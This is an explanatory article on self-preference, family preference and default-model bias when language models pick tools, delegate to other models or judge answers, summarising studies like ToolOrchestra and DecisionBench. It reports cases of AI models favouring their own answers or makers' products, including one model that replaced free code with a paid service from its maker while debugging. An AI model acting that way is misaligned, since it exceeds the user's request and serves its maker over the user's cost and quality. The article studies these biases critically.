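# Self-preference and default-model bias when language models choose tools, other models and winners

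## How language models choose, and when a preference is a bias

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and responds to requests by writing. Developers also let these models decide which software to run, which other model should do part of a job, and which of two answers is better. Researchers have found that some models score their own answers above answers that people think are equally good, some pass work to a smaller model from the same company, and some settle on one option whatever the task. A model may pick an option often because the option is good, so it is hard to tell whether such a preference is a bias.

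### Three kinds of choice

The simplest choice is among tools. A tool is an outside program that the model can call, such as a web search or a weather service. The model cannot inspect the program, so it relies on the tool's metadata: a name, a description and a list of parameters. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, sets out the format of this metadata and describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model finds and calls them based on its own reading of the request. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence when the catalogue is large: a search retrieves a shortlist of relevant tools, the software pastes their metadata into the prompt, and the model reasons its way to one of them. The wording of the metadata therefore matters, and so does the order, since models tend to favour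 tools near the top of the list. The protocol advises servers to list their tools in the same order every time, which helps with caching but also gives any advantage of the top place to the same tool on every request.

An entry on the list may itself be a language model. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) present models and ordinary tools in the same format, each with a name, a description and parameters. To describe a model, they ran it on ten sample tasks and had another model write up how it did. The orchestrator is the model that splits up the task and makes the calls, the model pool is the set of models it may call, and a delegation is a call that hands over a piece of work. Delegation differs from ordinary tool choice in that the orchestrator could often do the work itself, and some of the candidates may be closely related to it.

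The last kind of choice is judging, in which a language model scores or compares answers. Developers use these judges to rank models and select training data. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three methods: the judge can compare two answers and name a winner or a tie, score a single answer, or grade with the help of a reference solution. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of models grows, and single scores can miss small differences. Price plays no part in the verdict, so only the quality of an answer can justify a judge's preference for it.

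### One request from start to finish

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for delegation with eleven models from seven companies, includes the instructions and tool descriptions that its orchestrators received, so we can follow an example request. Suppose a user asks by what percentage a firm's revenue grew over ten years, and the figures are somewhere in a very long report.

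The harness, which is the software around the model, first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions (plan before acting, remember that calls cost money) and a list of tools. One tool is `call_model`. According to its description, it delegates the current subtask to a named peer. It takes three parameters: the peer's name, the subtask in words, and a budget in dollars. Another tool, `read_profile`, takes a model's name and returns a card with that model's record.

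The orchestrator reads all this, writes out some reasoning, and may ask for a card before choosing. One version of the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 is based on 105 trial tasks. It lists 27 passes out of 34 on numerical computation but only 12 out of 22 on long inputs, at almost two dollars per success. An orchestrator that relied on the card might send the percentage calculation to Claude and the long report to another model. In the benchmark's baseline condition there are no cards, and the orchestrator has only the names of its peers and whatever it learned to associate with them in training.

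The orchestrator then writes a call with the three parameters filled in. The harness runs the call, and the peer receives only the subtask as the orchestrator worded it and the peer's own standing instructions, not the earlier conversation. The peer's reply returns to the orchestrator as the tool's result. The orchestrator can then answer the user or call again, up to ten times per task in this benchmark. Su and colleagues use the same loop of reasoning, call and reply, with a limit of fifty turns.

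Because the peer depends entirely on the orchestrator's wording, a bad reply may not mean that the orchestrator chose the wrong peer. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that orchestrators often add details the user never gave when they pass on a search request. When the request concerned books that appeared after GPT-5's training data ended, only 4–6% of what GPT-5 added about the medium of the work was correct. To judge whether the orchestrator picked the right model, experimenters therefore have to check the request it wrote as well as its choice of model.

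### Four biases and one orchestrator

In a hypothetical example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is the orchestrator and has five options: a second copy of GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.1 from the rival company Anthropic, and two web search services, one of which OpenAI runs.

Self-preference means favouring oneself or one's own outputs more than quality justifies. GPT-5 would show it by giving a task to another copy of GPT-5 when Claude does that task better, or, as a judge, by ranking its own answer above an equally good one from Claude.

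A language model shows family preference when it favours models from its own series or developer more than their quality and cost justify. GPT-5 would show it by sending hard problems to GPT-5-mini, which gets them wrong, when Claude would have solved them at a price the user was willing to pay. Sending easy problems to GPT-5-mini to save money is not family preference.

Provider preference is a model's tendency to favor its maker's other products. GPT-5 would show it by picking OpenAI's search service over an equally good competitor, or by writing code that relies on OpenAI's paid services when the user had no wish to use them. *The Quiet Bundling*, a report, describes coding agents that choose their own makers' interfaces in this way. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) use "provider bias" more broadly to mean a systematic preference for any particular provider. Their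 opening example fits both senses: one of them asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug some code, and the model replaced the free speech-recognition software in it with a paid Google service. The same swap by an Anthropic model would be provider bias in their sense, but not a preference for its maker's own products.

Default-model bias is an orchestrator's habit of choosing the same option, often the strongest or best-known model, regardless of the task and the cost. The chosen model does not have to be related to the orchestrator. For example, GPT-5 would show this bias if it sent every task to Claude Opus 4.1, even looking up the date of a battle, which a web search would do for less money.

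Family preference and default-model bias can be hard to tell apart from the outside. If GPT-5 calls GPT-5-mini every time, either could explain it. Two changes to the set-up would help. One is to give the same options to an orchestrator from another company. If it calls GPT-5-mini just as often, family preference is a poor explanation. The other is to vary the difficulty of the work and the prices. An orchestrator that switches between OpenAI's large and small models as these change, but never leaves OpenAI, has no fixed default, though it may have a family preference. Su and colleagues found two patterns that need this kind of testing. GPT-5 mostly called GPT-5-mini, while Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B mostly called GPT-5.

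Much of the literature uses an older term, "self-enhancement bias". Zheng and colleagues brought it into this field from social psychology to describe the possibility that judges favour their own answers; the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) traces it to Brown's work on social cognition. Zheng and colleagues found that some judges gave their own answers more wins than human raters did, but the data were limited and the differences small, so they did not claim to have established the effect. They also noted that a controlled test would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

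In 2025, Su and colleagues extended the term to orchestrators and broadened its meaning. Their introduction uses it for the overuse of related models, as when GPT-5 calls GPT-5-mini. Their appendix reverses the labels, applying the term to Qwen3-8B's calls to GPT-5, an unrelated model, and using "other-enhancement bias" for GPT-5's calls to itself and to GPT-5-mini. It is therefore safer to identify the pattern by which model called which than by the name an author gives it.

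### Why a 70% share proves no bias

In an invented example, a company called Alder makes an orchestrator and some other models. The orchestrator assigns 100 tasks, 70 of them to Alder's models. Favouritism could explain that number, but so could very different situations.

| The pool | Alder's share under random choice | What the 70 calls amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models, seven of them Alder's, all equally good and equally cheap | 70% | Just what random choice would give |
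| Four models, one of them Alder's; it solves 90% of the work and each rival solves 60% | 25% | Probably too few |
| Four models, one of them Alder's; all solve 80%, but Alder's costs 1 cent a call and the rivals cost 10 | 25% | Too few |
| Four models, one of them Alder's, all equally good and equally cheap | 25% | A preference with no merit behind it |

In the second row, sending everything to Alder's model would solve about 90 pieces of work. The actual split solves about 81, assuming the orchestrator can't identify which pieces a rival would do better. In the third row, the 100 calls cost $3.70, but the same results could have been bought for $1.00. In both rows, the 30 calls that went elsewhere are the ones that may need explaining.

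Only the last row looks like bias, and even there the cause is uncertain. Alder's model may be chosen because it is listed first or has the most appealing description. A share that matches random choice can also be too high. Suppose Alder's model solves 30% of the work, its three rivals each solve 80%, and Alder's model receives 25 calls out of 100. Random choice would give it the same share, but its performance justifies far less.

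Differences in answer quality have distorted a real measurement in this way. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families, though no judge saw its own answers. The obvious statistic is how much more support a judge gives its own family than it gives the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and the Yi judge looked neutral. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set and Yi's the weakest, and across the four families the statistic closely tracked the strength of the answers (a correlation of 0.95). Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and compared the judges. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 7.6 points more than the other three judges did, and the Yi judge supported Yi's answers by the same margin. Both judges favoured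 their own families equally, but the first statistic had exaggerated the Qwen judge's bias because Qwen's answers were strong and hidden the Yi judge's because Yi's were weak.

### What to compare a preference with

A share or a score can be interpreted only against a standard, and researchers use four. The simplest is the chance level, the share an option would receive if the chooser picked at random from the pool. Gao and colleagues compute it for delegation within a company. If the pool holds *N* models and *k* of them come from the orchestrator's company, the chance level is (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1), because the orchestrator is excluded from both counts. OpenAI has two of the eleven models in their pool, so an OpenAI orchestrator that chose at random would call the other OpenAI model one time in ten. If a company has only one model in the pool, its chance level is zero, and its orchestrator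 cannot show family preference because there is no other model from that company to call.

The chance level does not reflect merit, so it is a fair standard only when the options are interchangeable. Blankenstein and colleagues built their test to meet that condition. They put tools in groups of five that could all answer the same requests, so an unbiased model would give each tool a fifth of the calls. Models in a pool are seldom interchangeable. If a model chooses a sibling at twice the chance level, it may be biased, or the sibling may be twice as useful.

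For judges, the usual remedy is to bring in outside raters. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) defines self-bias as a judge's systematic tendency to score its own answers above equally good answers from other models, with an independent rater, such as a human expert, deciding which answers are equally good. The judge's scores alone are not enough to show this bias, because if its own answers are weaker than the rest, a bias in their favour may only close the gap and make the scores look fair. Using outside raters is also difficult, since people disagree about quality and a judge may be generally stricter or more lenient than they are. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore adjust for each judge's general severity before they attribute anything to bias.

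Some tasks, such as arithmetic, need no rater because a program can check the answer. On these tasks, a researcher can separate cases where a judge chose its own wrong answer over a rival's correct one, which is harmful self-preference, from cases where it chose its own answer and was correct. This is the firmest standard of quality available, but it covers only questions with checkable answers and does not show why the judge chose its own answer. A model that made an error when answering may well repeat it when judging, and would have chosen the same wrong answer whoever had written it.

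Swapping names deals with that last difficulty more directly, because the experimenter changes only the label and keeps the judged material the same. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave judges identical material, labelled in some runs as the judge's own selection and in others as another language model's work, regardless of which was true. Blankenstein and colleagues similarly shuffled the names of tools within a group and left the descriptions in place. If the choice follows the name, quality cannot be the reason, because it has not changed. Such experiments cannot measure how much the name matters when the judge does not see it, as is the case in many evaluations.

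## Counting which models an orchestrator calls

The most direct way to look for a preference in an orchestrator is to give it a list of models, let it work, and count how often it calls each one. Su and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, published such counts in November 2025 and presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their main aim was to train a better orchestrator, and they used the counts to argue that developers can't get a good one just by writing instructions for an existing model.

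### The pilot

The pilot had two orchestrators, GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B. Both could call the same four models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-32B and the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Both received the same prompt, with instructions to get the best results at the lowest cost. The tasks were 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of PhD-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities.

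Su and colleagues report that GPT-5 made 66% of its calls to GPT-5-mini, 32% to a copy of itself and 2% to the programming model. It never called Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B made 73% of its calls to GPT-5, 16% to Qwen3-32B and 5% to each of the other two. OpenAI made two of the four models and Alibaba made the other two, so an orchestrator that chose at random would send half its calls to each company's models. GPT-5 sent 98% of its calls to OpenAI models, while Qwen3-8B sent 21% of its calls to Alibaba models. By this count, GPT-5 looks strongly biased towards its own family and Qwen3-8B against its own.

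Su and colleagues' appendix swaps the names of the two biases, probably by switching its two examples. It defines "other-enhancement bias" as favouring stronger models regardless of cost, which fits Qwen3-8B and not GPT-5. A revised manuscript submitted to the conference ICLR has the same mix-up.

### Six orchestrators and seven models

In the larger main experiment, six models took turns as the orchestrator, working only from a prompt. Two Qwen mathematics models and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B joined the pool, which grew to seven models. The orchestrators could also search the web, search a local index and run code. Besides the exam, they worked on FRAMES, whose 824 questions each require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench, in which a model serves customers of an airline, a shop or a telecom company.

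The table gives the average number of calls per task across the three benchmarks, based on the counts Su and colleagues published. It combines the four Qwen models into one column and omits calls to ordinary tools.

| Orchestrator | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Four Qwen models | Llama-3.3-70B | All model calls | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 8.5 | GPT-5-mini, 66% |
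| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7.2 | GPT-5, 86% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 10.1 | GPT-5, 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 8.4 | GPT-5, 71% |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 5.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 8.5 | GPT-5, 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 8.4 | Llama-3.3-70B, 57% |

GPT-5's shares match the pilot's to the nearest percentage point, and Qwen3-8B's are close, so the patterns held with a larger pool and two more benchmarks.

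Family preference can't explain why four of the six orchestrators mostly called GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1 had no other Claude model in the pool to call. Qwen models made up four of the models in the pool, more than half, but both Qwen orchestrators gave them only about a quarter of their calls. Llama-Nemotron-49B, NVIDIA's reworking of a Llama model, hardly ever called Llama-3.3-70B. If these four orchestrators were biased at all, default-model bias is a better explanation. GPT-5 was probably the best model in the pool, so calling it was a mistake only when a cheaper model could have done the task.

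Family preference is a possible explanation for the other two. GPT-5 sent 98% of its model calls to OpenAI's models, which make up two of the seven models in the pool, or 29%. The pool lists both GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini as code writers and as general models, so OpenAI fills four of the nine places when counted by role, or 44%, but 98% is far above that too. The other orchestrators had the same options, and none of them called GPT-5-mini more than 1.6 times per task, while GPT-5 called it 5.6 times. The model's merits alone therefore don't explain how often GPT-5 called it.

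This difference may not come from bias, though. Claude or Qwen3-8B may gain a lot by calling GPT-5, because GPT-5 is stronger than they are, while GPT-5 gains much less from calling a copy of itself. If GPT-5 also has to save money, a cheap model such as GPT-5-mini is the natural choice. Saving money doesn't explain why GPT-5 never called Qwen3-32B, which is also a small model. The orchestrators were told that Qwen3-32B is strong in mathematics but only moderate at coding and sometimes gets parameters wrong, which may be why GPT-5 didn't call it. The other five orchestrators did call Qwen3-32B, but only between 0.1 and 1.4 times per task.

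Llama-3.3-70B is the best candidate for self-preference because it called itself 4.8 times per task, while no other orchestrator called it more than 1.1 times. Llama is one of only two models in the pool whose own scores Su and colleagues report. Without tools, it scored 3.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 23.4% for GPT-5, so quality can't justify the preference. Cost might, since an answer cost half a cent from Llama and 6.2 cents from GPT-5. Removing the cost instruction or giving Llama's description a different name could help separate self-preference from an effort to save money, but Su and colleagues report neither test.

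The counts also don't show how an orchestrator would recognise a model from its own family. Su and colleagues do not print the orchestrator's prompt, so readers can't tell whether it included the models' real names. If it gave only written descriptions without names, GPT-5-mini's name can't be the reason GPT-5 picked it.

### A second pool

A better test of family preference is to change the pool and see whether the orchestrator still favors models from its own family. Su and colleagues did this with GPT-5, though for a different purpose. The new pool had eight models: two Claude models, two from OpenAI (o3-mini and GPT-4o), and one each from four other developers. GPT-5 sent 66% of its calls to Claude Opus 4.1 and 25% to the smaller Claude model. OpenAI's two models together received 6%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

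This result is hard to reconcile with a general preference for OpenAI's models. It rules out the simplest explanation of the 98%, that GPT-5 chooses OpenAI models whatever the alternatives are. A weaker preference is still possible, because o3-mini and GPT-4o were older models and GPT-5 may favour OpenAI models only when they are competitive.

GPT-5's choices don't fit a fixed preference for the strongest model either. It called GPT-5-mini twice as often as the stronger GPT-5 in the first pool, but chose the most expensive Claude model most of the time in the second. Su and colleagues describe this as a shift in bias from weaker models to stronger ones, which summarizes the two counts but doesn't explain them. Because the direction changed with the pool, the choices may not reflect a single bias.

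### What the extra models did to the scores

Su and colleagues ran every orchestrator twice, first with only the basic tools (search, code and the functions each task needs) and then with the seven models as well. The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved in each setup. Costs are in US cents per task, averaged over the exam and FRAMES.

| Orchestrator | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
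|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1 → 21.2 | 74.0 → 57.5 | 77.7 → 62.3 | 30.2 → 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8 → 34.6 | 63.5 → 72.8 | 46.0 → 76.8 | 76.2 → 52.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.0 → 32.8 | 39.5 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 75.6 | 12.3 → 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7 → 30.6 | 26.5 → 68.9 | 40.7 → 72.3 | 1.3 → 27.6 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 6.8 → 25.8 | 28.2 → 57.9 | 23.2 → 66.7 | 2.5 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 → 19.7 | 42.3 → 52.4 | 17.6 → 55.8 | 2.8 → 19.7 |

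Five orchestrators improved, some enormously. GPT-5 got much worse on all three benchmarks, although it could have worked as before without calling the extra models.

Defaulting to GPT-5 raised Qwen3-8B's exam score more than sixfold and its cost about twentyfold. Qwen3-8B then scored slightly below GPT-5 with basic tools (30.6 against 35.1) at nearly the same cost (27.6 cents against 30.2), roughly as we would expect if GPT-5 was answering most of the questions. Claude benefited even more from delegating to GPT-5, because its scores rose and its cost fell compared with working alone.

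### Why GPT-5 got worse

Su and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-5's bias, particularly its tendency to call GPT-5-mini. The other rows of the table give this some support. Qwen3-235B and Claude handed most of their model calls to GPT-5 and finished within about two points of GPT-5's own scores on all three benchmarks, except for a 2.3-point gap for Qwen3-235B on the exam. Handing work to a strong model therefore need not lower scores much, but GPT-5 mostly handed its work to a weaker one.

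GPT-5's choice of a weaker model does not by itself show bias. Its prompt included an instruction to keep costs low, and its cost fell by 41%. A model that follows such an instruction will use the cheap assistant and may lose some accuracy. Choosing GPT-5-mini to save money can also be reasonable. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a study of orchestrators that create their own assistants, GPT-5-mini working alone solved 54.6% of the tasks for 5.2 cents each, and the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet working alone solved 53.9% for 19 cents.

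But GPT-5 failed by the standard of its own instruction, because it scored lower and cost almost three times as much when it had tools and seven models to call than when it had no tools. Its score fell from 23.4 to 21.2 on the exam and from 66.3 to 57.5 on FRAMES, while the cost rose from 6.2 to 17.8 cents.

Even so, this failure isn't evidence of family preference, because nobody has shown that the first pool contained a better model to delegate to than GPT-5-mini. Su and colleagues do not report how GPT-5-mini or any of the Qwen models in the pool performed alone. The better option we know of was for GPT-5 to do more of the work itself, so its mistake may have been delegating too much. It might have lost just as many points by delegating to Qwen3-32B.

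GPT-5 also did worse in the second pool, where it sent nine calls in ten to Claude models. Its exam score was 16.4, even lower than with GPT-5-mini, and its τ²-Bench score was 44.8, also far below the 77.7 it reached with basic tools. A preference for OpenAI's own models can't have caused those losses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 19.8 on the exam with basic tools, so in both pools GPT-5 was delegating to models weaker than itself.

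Su and colleagues also give some evidence that the drop does not depend on one prompt. RestGPT, an older framework in which the model plans in broad steps before picking tools, fell from 35.6 to 21.6 on the exam when they ran it on GPT-5 and added the models. More reasoning helped little, with GPT-5 scoring 17.7 at low reasoning effort, 21.2 at medium and 22.1 at high. Grading errors do not explain the drop either. GPT-5 itself judged whether answers were correct, but people who checked 100 exam questions found that it misjudged only 1–2% of them, and a Qwen judge gave the GPT-5 orchestrator nearly the same score.

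Su and colleagues did not force different choices while keeping everything else the same, which would settle the matter. They could have made GPT-5 send the same subtasks to Qwen3-32B, or to GPT-5 every time, and compared the scores. They could also have removed the cost instruction. If GPT-5 then switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, the instruction would explain most of the pattern.

Wording of this kind has a large effect on the orchestrator that Su and colleagues trained. When they told it to ignore cost, it scored 39.2 on the exam at 25.7 cents per task. When they asked for reasonable performance on a limited budget, it scored 30.6 at 4.6 cents. Its headline scores come from an instruction in between, to balance cost and reduce the use of expensive models.

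GPT-5 saved under a cost instruction, but other models may not. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) tested models that choose how a group of models should work together on a problem, for example by making a single attempt or using a more expensive procedure. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved 73.8% of the problems using 71,300 tokens (pieces of text) on average. When it was shown the cost of each procedure along with some examples, it solved 78.3% but used 88,600 tokens. Larger Llama and Gemma models chose a more expensive procedure than necessary in 63–71% of cases.

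### Training an orchestrator

Blankenstein and colleagues' remedy for biased tool choice is to filter out the irrelevant tools and choose at random among the rest. This suits interchangeable options, but not a pool of models that ranges from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to GPT-5. For that pool, Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. They started from Qwen3-8B, the small model that had sent 73% of its calls to GPT-5 in the pilot.

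Each round of training begins with a task, which comes either from an existing collection of questions or from ToolScale, a set of 4,063 synthetic tasks in ten areas such as finance, medicine and travel. A language model wrote the databases, tools and correct sequences of actions for the ToolScale tasks. NVIDIA's blog post *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* reports that the released model was trained on only 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts.

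The experimenters then give the orchestrator a random subset of the available tools and models, and vary the prices using the rates of ten companies that sell access to models. Always calling GPT-5 may therefore work for one combination but be impossible or wasteful in the next. Finally, they add a user's preference in words. In one example, a company employee with confidential data asks the orchestrator to avoid outside services and use models that run on the company's own machines.

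The orchestrator attempts the task several times, and each attempt gets a score. For every attempt, the experimenters record whether the answer was correct (1 or 0), the cost and the time taken (both as negative numbers, so that less is better), and how often it called each tool. They rescale each of these quantities across the attempts:

normalised value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The best attempt on each measure therefore gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If all the attempts are equal on a measure, they all get 0 for it. The experimenters multiply each normalised value by a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects the user's preferences, and add the results. A wrong answer gets a total reward of 0, however cheap it was.

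In an invented example, the user gives full weight to correctness and cost and none to anything else. The orchestrator makes three attempts. One calls GPT-5 and gets the right answer for 30 cents, one calls GPT-5-mini and gets the right answer for 10 cents, and one guesses wrongly for 2 cents. The attempts score 0, 0.71 and 1 on cost. The first attempt earns 1 in total, the second earns 1.71, and the third earns 0 because it was wrong.

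In the last step, the training method, GRPO, compares the attempts by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives about +0.14, +1.15 and −1.29 here. The update then makes the choices in the second attempt much more likely, those in the first slightly more likely, and those in the third less likely. On a harder question, GPT-5-mini might fail, and the call to GPT-5 would then get the largest boost. If all the attempts earn nearly the same reward, the experimenters discard the group because there is little to learn from it.

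This reward doesn't depend on a model's family or on how evenly the calls are spread across models. A preference for one model disappears only if it costs more money, takes more time, lowers accuracy, or goes against what the user wants, so a preference that has none of these effects could survive.

In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to divide up tasks and assign the parts to nine commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. To prevent preferences based on names, they showed the orchestrator only labels such as "worker 1" during reinforcement learning and reshuffled the labels for each episode, so it had to learn from results which worker was good at what. A correct answer earned a reward of at least 0.9 out of 1, with the last tenth depending on cost, and a wrong answer earned at most 0.1. The system solved 77.0% of tasks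 on average across thirteen benchmarks. Hiding the names removes one way for family preference to arise, but the benchmark score doesn't show whether visible names would have made a difference.

### How the trained orchestrator performed

The trained model, Orchestrator-8B, scored 37.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, 76.3 on FRAMES and 80.2 on τ²-Bench, at 9.2 cents per task. Su and colleagues emphasise that it beat GPT-5 with basic tools, which scored 35.1, 74.0 and 77.7 at 30.2 cents. The lead on τ²-Bench depends on their own run of GPT-5, because OpenAI had reported a score of 84.2 that Su and colleagues could not fully reproduce.

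The comparison with the untrained Qwen3-8B is more informative, because the two orchestrators started as the same model and had the same tools and model pool. Training raised the exam score from 30.6 to 37.1 and cut the cost to a third. It also reduced calls to GPT-5 from 6.0 per task to 1.6. The trained model, Orchestrator-8B, made another 1.7 calls to GPT-5-mini and 1.3 to Qwen3-32B. Its total model calls were 4.9, compared with 8.4 for Qwen3-8B, and it ran more local searches. Qwen3-8B's heavy use of GPT-5 was therefore wasteful, since a model of the same size could do better with about a quarter as many calls to it. In the revised manuscript, a smaller version with 1.7 billion parameters scored 32.3 on the exam for 12.6 cents.

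Su and colleagues say on their project page that their trained model, Orchestrator-8B, makes more balanced calls and has no strong bias towards any tool or model. The first claim is true, but the second does not follow from it, because an orchestrator may have good reasons to make unbalanced calls. *SciOrch* (2026) reports another trained orchestrator's choices by scientific discipline. That orchestrator sent all its energy questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the best single model on them. Claude was also the best single model in chemistry, but there the orchestrator called Gemini 3 Pro most often. *SciOrch* suggests that a model that is not the best at answering whole questions may still be the best at one part of the work, such as reading a figure. The better evidence for Orchestrator-8B is that it solved more tasks for less money.

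Su and colleagues also tested Orchestrator-8B on the second pool, where GPT-5 mostly called Claude. It scored 22.0 on the exam, 73.8 on FRAMES and 48.8 on τ²-Bench for 34.8 cents. It beat all six prompted orchestrators on every benchmark and cost less than any of them. The researchers describe the models in this pool as unseen in training, although their list of training tools includes one of them, Google's Gemma-3-27B, in a different role. The exam score is well below 37.1, which is not surprising because the orchestrator could no longer call GPT-5. With the first pool and new prices, the scores hardly changed and the cost was 7.5 cents.

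These tests show that the skill carries over to other pools, but not that the preferences do, because Su and colleagues give no call counts for Orchestrator-8B in the second pool. We also don't know which part of the training made the difference. Su and colleagues tried removing the filters that discard unhelpful attempts, but did not report a version trained with a fixed pool, fixed prices or no reward for low cost. Other researchers can count the model's calls, since NVIDIA has released it, though only for research and development.

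### Newer models

All these counts come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models score much higher. The tracking site LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists scores of 70.0 and 63.9 on Humanity's Last Exam in autumn 2026, far above the 37.1 that was impressive a year before. The bias that lowered GPT-5's score by fourteen points may have a different effect on a newer model, or may be absent.

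The closest repeat with 2026 models is the delegation benchmark by Gao and colleagues, in which some orchestrators called models from their own company more often than chance and others did not. Its pool and tasks are different, so it can't show whether GPT-5's successors would make the same choices from the original list.

More recent evidence on default models comes mostly from routers, which are simpler than orchestrators and send each whole request to one model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes a failure that Lai and Ye call routing collapse. Some routers predict a score for each model and pick the one with the highest score. As the budget grows, they increasingly pick the most expensive model, even when a cheaper one would do. Lai and Ye trace this to small prediction errors, which determine the choice when several models are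 almost tied. A larger budget adds more strong, expensive models to the options. An orchestrator that keeps calling the strongest model could be making a similar error, without any influence from loyalty or reputation.

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) found that routers often send most of the requests from one source, such as a particular benchmark, to a single model regardless of how difficult each request is. This resembles default-model bias, except that the default changes with the subject. The study also found that spreading requests widely can be a mistake, because only a few models offered the best accuracy for their price, and many commercial routers sent requests to models that did not. A pool of three models, and usually just two, came close to the best accuracy a router could achieve by sending harder requests to stronger models. An ideal orchestrator might therefore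 make almost all its calls to two models, as GPT-5 did in the pilot, and the counts alone would not show whether it had picked the right two.

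## Delegation compared with chance

Su and colleagues counted calls but did not work out what an unbiased orchestrator would have done with the same pool. For each orchestrator in DecisionBench, published in May 2026, Gao and colleagues compared the share of calls that went to its own company's models with the share that random choice would produce.

The pool has eleven models, with prices as of 29 April 2026: two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and one each from Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. Each model served as orchestrator on 425 tasks from three existing benchmarks: 133 GAIA questions that call for research and tool use, 132 customer-service conversations from τ-bench, and 160 BFCL exercises that require correct function calls over several turns. Each orchestrator did every task once under each of five conditions, for a total of 23,375 runs.

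The conditions differ in the information the orchestrator could access about its peers. In the baseline it had only their names. In three others, the prompt described every peer and the orchestrator could also open a fuller card on each one. These descriptions came from public claims and leaderboards collected by one person, from pass rates on trial tasks, or from assessments by two models outside the pool. In the last condition, the prompt described none of the peers, but the orchestrator could open the cards with pass rates.

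### The chance level in a real pool

The chance level is the probability that a randomly chosen peer comes from the orchestrator's own company. For a company with *k* of the *N* models, it is (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1), since the orchestrator can't be its own peer. In this pool, that is (2 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 10%, for every orchestrator from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The comparison excludes the three companies with a single model. Counting the orchestrator as a possible peer would raise the chance level to 2/11, or 18%, and an orchestrator choosing at random would then seem to avoid its own company.

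Gao and colleagues divide the actual share by the chance level, so a ratio of 1 means the orchestrator called its sibling as often as random choice would. The table gives their reported ratios. The numbers of sibling calls can be calculated from the ratios and the totals.

| Orchestrator | Its sibling | All delegations | Calls to the sibling | Expected at random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
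| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 52 | 19 | 5.2 | 3.65 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 | 5 | 2.7 | 1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 594 | 91 | 59.4 | 1.53 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 594 | 88 | 59.4 | 1.48 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Gemini-3-Flash | not stated | – | – | 0.70 |

The two Claude models were neutral on this measure. Gao and colleagues call it "vendor self-preference", but no orchestrator chooses itself, so the measure could reveal family preference rather than self-preference.

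The second-highest ratio is weak evidence of self-preference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made five calls to its sibling where random choice would give two or three, and an orchestrator choosing at random would make five or more about one time in eight. GPT-5.5's 19 calls are stronger evidence. If each call were an independent random choice, the probability of so many would be below one in a million, but the calls may not be independent. An orchestrator can make up to ten in one task, so 19 calls could in principle come from just two tasks.

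### Siblings that deserve the calls

The chance level is the same for all ten peers, although they differ in ability. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 93% on GAIA as the orchestrator, while the average across the eleven models was 41%, so Gemini-3-Flash had good reason to call it more than one time in ten. Gemini-3-Flash did call Gemini-3.1-Pro more often than chance, but Gemini-3.1-Pro called Gemini-3-Flash less often than chance. This suggests that the orchestrators were looking for a stronger model, since a preference for Google's models should have raised both ratios.

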